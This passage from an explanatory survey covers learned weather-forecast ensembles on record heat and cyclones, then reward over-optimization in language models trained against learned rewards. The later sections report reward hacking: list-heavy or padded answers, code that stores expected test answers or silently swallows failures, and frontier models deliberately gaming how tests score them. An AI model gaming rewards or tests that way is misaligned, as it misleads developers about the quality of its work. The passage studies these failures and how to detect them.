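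The choice of reference data may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting analyses, which were slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the ERA5 heat and cold records. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for two-day forecasts, using the same reference for every model. On record temperatures, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES did best when the reference was its own analyses. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that learned models are especially weak beyond the record is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

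Zhang and colleagues' study used only single forecasts, so it did not measure the spread of possible outcomes. A forecast of 38°C before a record of 41°C is a failed warning if its range was 37 to 39°C, but not if its range was 34 to 42°C.

### Record heat outside the forecast range

Newer learned models produce ensembles, and some learn to do so through their training score. For members $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and an outcome $y$, this is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

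$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}|x_i - x_j|.$$

Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 40°C, two members that both predict 38°C score 2, while members at 38°C and 42°C score 0. The second term lowers the score when members differ, but only as much as the errors justify. FGN, also called WeatherNext 2, is trained to minimize this score. GenCast instead uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to turn random noise into possible weather.

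Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. They counted how often record heat exceeded every member, at lead times from half a day to five days. They also divided the number of records that occurred by the number the forecast probabilities implied, for which 1 is ideal (shown here for three-day forecasts):

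| Ensemble | Records above every member | Observed ÷ forecast records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The percentages are hard to judge alone, because a well-calibrated ensemble will also miss many records if they are hard to predict. If an ensemble of $N$ members correctly gives each record a chance of $p$ beforehand, the share of records above every member is

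$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{N+1}}{(N+1)\,p}.$$

With 50 members, this is about 4% when $p$ is 50% and 98% when $p$ is 0.1%. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, but it forecast records too often. The last column is therefore better evidence that the learned ensembles gave record heat a suitable probability, at least on average.

Results were less favourable against weather station measurements, where 50 to 52% of records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based one. The increase probably comes partly from comparing a measurement at one spot with a forecast for a whole grid cell.

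The results of Van Velthoven and colleagues also show that a model can score well and still warn poorly of extreme heat. They tested four learned ensembles on heat that exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations of the yearly extremes. On the part of the CRPS above that threshold, all four scored at least 55% better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. But most of the gain came from giving less probability to extreme heat that did not occur. WeatherNext 2 gave heat above the threshold only 68% of the probability that its frequency justified, and two other learned ensembles gave it more than twice the justified probability. Only 28 cases were this extreme, some of them probably from the same heatwave, so these figures are rough.

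The physics-based ensemble overestimated the probability of this extreme heat by a factor of more than eight, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it underestimated the probability of records. The studies used different reference data, grids and thresholds. The choice of reference data alone greatly changes which events count as records. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

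Neither study compares the width of the ensembles before records with their width before ordinary days. In one example, the physics-based ensemble narrowed around temperatures that were too low as the heatwave of 19 July 2022 approached London. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, all its members were below the actual temperature, while the learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

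### Good tracks and weak winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because their strongest winds cover a small area. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 cyclones. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it placed near the cyclone's true position, using the storms that all the models tracked well enough:

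| Model | Years | Storms scored | Share on which it beat the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

FGN and GenCast were also better at locating the areas of strongest wind in 2025. But they underestimated the peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

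To check the spread, Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the true wind at each point among the ensemble's values, much as a conformal p-value ranks a new input. With 49 members and the right spread, the true wind should take each of the 50 possible ranks 2% of the time. For FGN and GenCast, it fell outside the ensemble's range too often, especially above it, so their spread was too small. The physics-based ensemble's spread was too large. These results pool all the selected cyclones, so they don't show whether the spread widened for unprecedented ones or how often the winds in those cyclones fell outside it.

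Better training data may partly correct the weak winds in the forecasts, since ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learns from a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later.

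It can also run 1,000 members instead of the usual 50, which makes rare outcomes easier to find. If a storm has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in any one member, it has a 10% chance of appearing in at least one of 50 and an 86% chance of appearing in at least one of 1,000.

Adding ensemble members cannot correct a model's wrong probabilities. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 100 years of simulated climate and ran it 50,000 times. It gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. But the researchers could still use its forecasts to identify which runs of the original physics-based simulator were heading towards extreme heat. By duplicating those runs and stopping others, they accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years with an ensemble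 of only 400 physics-based runs.

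## Language models trained against a learned reward

Training a language model against a learned reward changes the inputs that the reward has to score. Developers first ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. They use those choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. As the new responses become less like the ones people compared, the reward model has to extrapolate. When the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, developers call this *over-optimization* or *reward hacking*.

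Protein engineers have the same difficulty when they search for designs with high predicted fitness, but they can measure a design in the laboratory, which no instrument can do for the quality of a paragraph.

### From human choices to a score

Most reward models assume that the chance of a person preferring response $y_2$ to response $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

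Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. A response that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Developers fit $r$ by maximum likelihood. The score comes with no indication of how many comparisons support it.

There are two common ways to use the scores. *Best-of-n* leaves the language model alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, usually by maximizing

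$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away. The *KL divergence* is the usual measure of that movement:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction is the same likelihood ratio used to correct conformal intervals for protein designs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the starting model gave a response once in 1,000 times and the trained model always gave it, the model would have moved by $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats.

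Best-of-n selection makes a response $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely, where $u$ is the fraction of the starting model's responses that score lower. The distance from the starting model is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. It equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$.

### True reward falls while predicted reward rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's score as the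 true reward.

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or $n \approx 1{,}400$. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

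The proxy's own score kept rising beyond the peak, roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who has only the proxy therefore gets no warning. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses by the proxy's score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. (The gold model is a learned judge too. It gave 0.55 to a later answer about potholes, more than it gave the sponge.)

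KL divergence alone is a poor warning signal. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning diverged much farther than best-of-n before performance peaked, so no single limit suits both. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A new punctuation habit can add many nats without doing harm, while a small, targeted change can do damage and add only a few. The KL penalty worked no better than early stopping in these experiments, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

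Part of the gap between predicted and true reward is a selection effect that needs no extrapolation. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score raises the true reward by a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the rise in the proxy score. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. But the true reward never falls under this model, so the observed fall needs another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for instance, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Noise with a different distribution could also contribute.

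### The curve with newer models

The same pattern appears in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the true reward. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

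Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data lets a developer go. In their theory, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about any others. With a budget of $K$ nats, the average gain over the starting model is then at most

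$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving farther cannot raise this limit. If $p$ is 1, that point comes at 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and at 13.3 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak true reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95 to 99% of its variation, though $\log M$ did about equally well for the smallest proxy. This result comes closest to measuring an explored region in nats. But the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar responses, and developers use reward models because they generalize. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses,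 without reinforcement learning.

Collecting new comparisons during training moves the explored region along with the model, much as active learning does for simulated atoms. Under assumptions they had not tested, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward. Each extra round should therefore add less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

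### Five reward models instead of one

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can be used to flag responses that the reward model cannot judge, or to lower the reward during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the second use in a setup like Gao's. The five members started from the same pretrained network and used the same comparisons, differing only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the final scoring layer.

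The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose two responses both deserve a score of 0. The members score the first response 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and all five give the second response a 1. Both responses have a mean of 1. For the first response, the lowest score is 0 and the mean minus half the variance is −1, so either method removes the overestimate. The second response still gets a 1 under all three methods because the members agree.

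With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final true reward by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimization up to $n = 12{,}500$, but averaging the members' rewards did when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the remaining over-optimization without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

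The disagreement also grew as training changed the language model. When Coste and colleagues trained against the ensemble's mean reward, the variance among members nearly tripled with correct labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This suggests that disagreement could serve as an alarm, but the variance was averaged over responses, so it does not show whether the members disagreed about the particular responses they overrated.

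### What changes when pretraining differs

Reward models in an ensemble that share pretraining start with the same internal features. If those features make an evasive answer look like a careful one, fine-tuning on the same comparisons is likely to leave every model with the same confusion. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this by pretraining five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random starts and different samples of the same web text. They fine-tuned each network five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

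The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they chose the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63, which reproduces 89% of the apparent gain, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35, which reproduces 76%.

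Greater diversity also gave better summaries. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting model, when the ensembles used their mean score to choose the best of 64:

| Parameters per member | Single model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
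| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The larger model learned from the same comparisons, so it may share some of the errors. Evaluation with a separate language model as the judge showed more over-optimization in reinforcement learning.

Pretraining the ensemble members differently did not stop reward hacking. In the human comparison data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every member gave higher rewards for these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may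 extrapolate in the same direction. Similarly, the carbon potentials' energy predictions agreed with each other but were wrong.

Separate pretraining removes only one source of shared error. The members still learned from the same comparisons, so a slight preference for longer summaries in those data affects them all.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why no statistical treatment of the scores can solve this. Let the error of judge $j$ be $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ judges and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Then

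$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement among the judges does not measure the error they share. If the shared error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 1, a single judge has a total error variance of 2, the average of five judges has 1.2, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1. The paper's limit on how much a best-of-n search can overstate quality grows with the square root of this variance, so using five judges lowers the limit by 23% and using infinitely many would lower it by 29%.

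Better analysis of the scores also cannot recover the common error $c$. If responses containing lists are worth 1 point less than assumed, and every judge overrates them by 1 point, the scores stay the same. Detecting the error requires an outside measurement of quality, but noise in a single such measurement cannot be distinguished from a common error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose two outside measurements with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

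Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgment of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, as the reward for training a model on school mathematics. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The test is imperfect because one of the four judges was the model being trained, but the other three did not change.

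### Intervals and distances for reward models

Newer reward models try to estimate their uncertainty directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several quantiles of the reward for each response, calibrates an interval with conformal prediction, and uses the interval's width in training. Training breaks the exchangeability that an ordinary conformal guarantee needs, and weighting the calibration responses by likelihood ratio would help little in practice. After best-of-60,000 selection, a typical response has a likelihood ratio of about 22,000, so a finite 90% interval would require roughly 200,000 calibration responses.

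*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models within a common framework and excludes their effect on later training. This makes the uncertainty estimates easier to compare, but leaves them untested on the responses that optimization produces, where they matter most.

Distance in feature space has given more direct evidence. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to keep features that help predict people's choices and discard the rest. They compute each new response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses and flag the response if a distance that large should occur less than 1% of the time. GPT-4 separately labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive.

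Across four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, hacked responses lay much farther out than normal ones. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. In the features of an ordinary reward model, outliers were scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. The choice of features mattered a great deal, as it did for atoms and photographs.

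Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty. On 57% of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 rated responses from Llama 2 trained this way better than responses from Llama 2 trained with a KL penalty. It rated them worse on 13%, and the rest were ties. On prompts about avoiding harm, the gap was smaller, at 30% to 24%.

GPT-4 checked for kinds of hacking that researchers already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence about new kinds. Discarding features could even hide some new kinds. If every response in the comparisons was polite, politeness would not help predict people's choices. A reward model trained this way might then discard that feature, and a rude response could look ordinary.

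### What counts as explored after training on the web

A language model pretrained on much of the web has been trained on text about almost every subject, but its reward model is trained on a much smaller set of comparisons. A response can therefore resemble the pretraining text even when the reward model's score for it is mostly extrapolation. The text, the task or the way familiar parts are combined can also be unfamiliar.

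Nearly every long response from a language model is new, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 pieces. Detectors therefore use likelihoods or internal features instead of checking for exact matches with earlier text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning Llama models on familiar text can improve their detection of unfamiliar text. Detectors that flag only low likelihoods tend to miss repetitive text, as they do simple images, because it is easy to predict. Repetition is also one of the most common signs of reward hacking.

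A task can be new to a reward model even when all its words are familiar. Miao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on one collection of comparisons. The models agreed with people on about 74% of held-out pairs about helpfulness, but on only 58 to 60% of pairs from a different collection, HelpSteer, where guessing gives 50%. HelpSteer may simply be harder, so novelty may not explain the whole drop. The drop is still a useful warning, but a developer sees it only after recognizing that the task is new and collecting labels for it.

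Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination are harder to catch, because each part looks normal on its own. The rise in list-form answers is a related case, in which the whole response is familiar and only the frequency of lists is new. A detector that examines one response at a time would miss this change. A monitor that bets on the stream of responses could detect it quickly, but only if someone thinks of counting lists. If lists go from 8% to 50% of responses, the best bet reaches a capital of 100 after about eight responses on average.

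A program that stores the expected test answers instead of computing them still consists of ordinary code, so researchers look for the cheating itself. *EvilGenie* (2025) checks solutions with language-model judges and with tests hidden from the programming model. Some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, so a failure does not prove cheating.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives the judge several solutions to compare. Judges did best when they cited specific lines, such as a stored answer or an error handler that silently lets a failure pass. They often dismissed deliberately empty implementations as poor engineering, even after the researchers made the instructions more explicit. On average, each judge gave consistent answers across three runs in 90.1% of cases, though it could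 still make the same error every time.

Current models also cheat in a way the early experiments did not cover. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes models that reason about how a test will score them and then take several steps to obtain the score dishonestly. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for such strategies, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the reward on purpose. The later experiments, on models of up to a few billion parameters, support the findings that true reward rises and then falls and that reward models in an ensemble can share errors. They don't establish that a distance limit or an ensemble would restrain a model that cheats deliberately.
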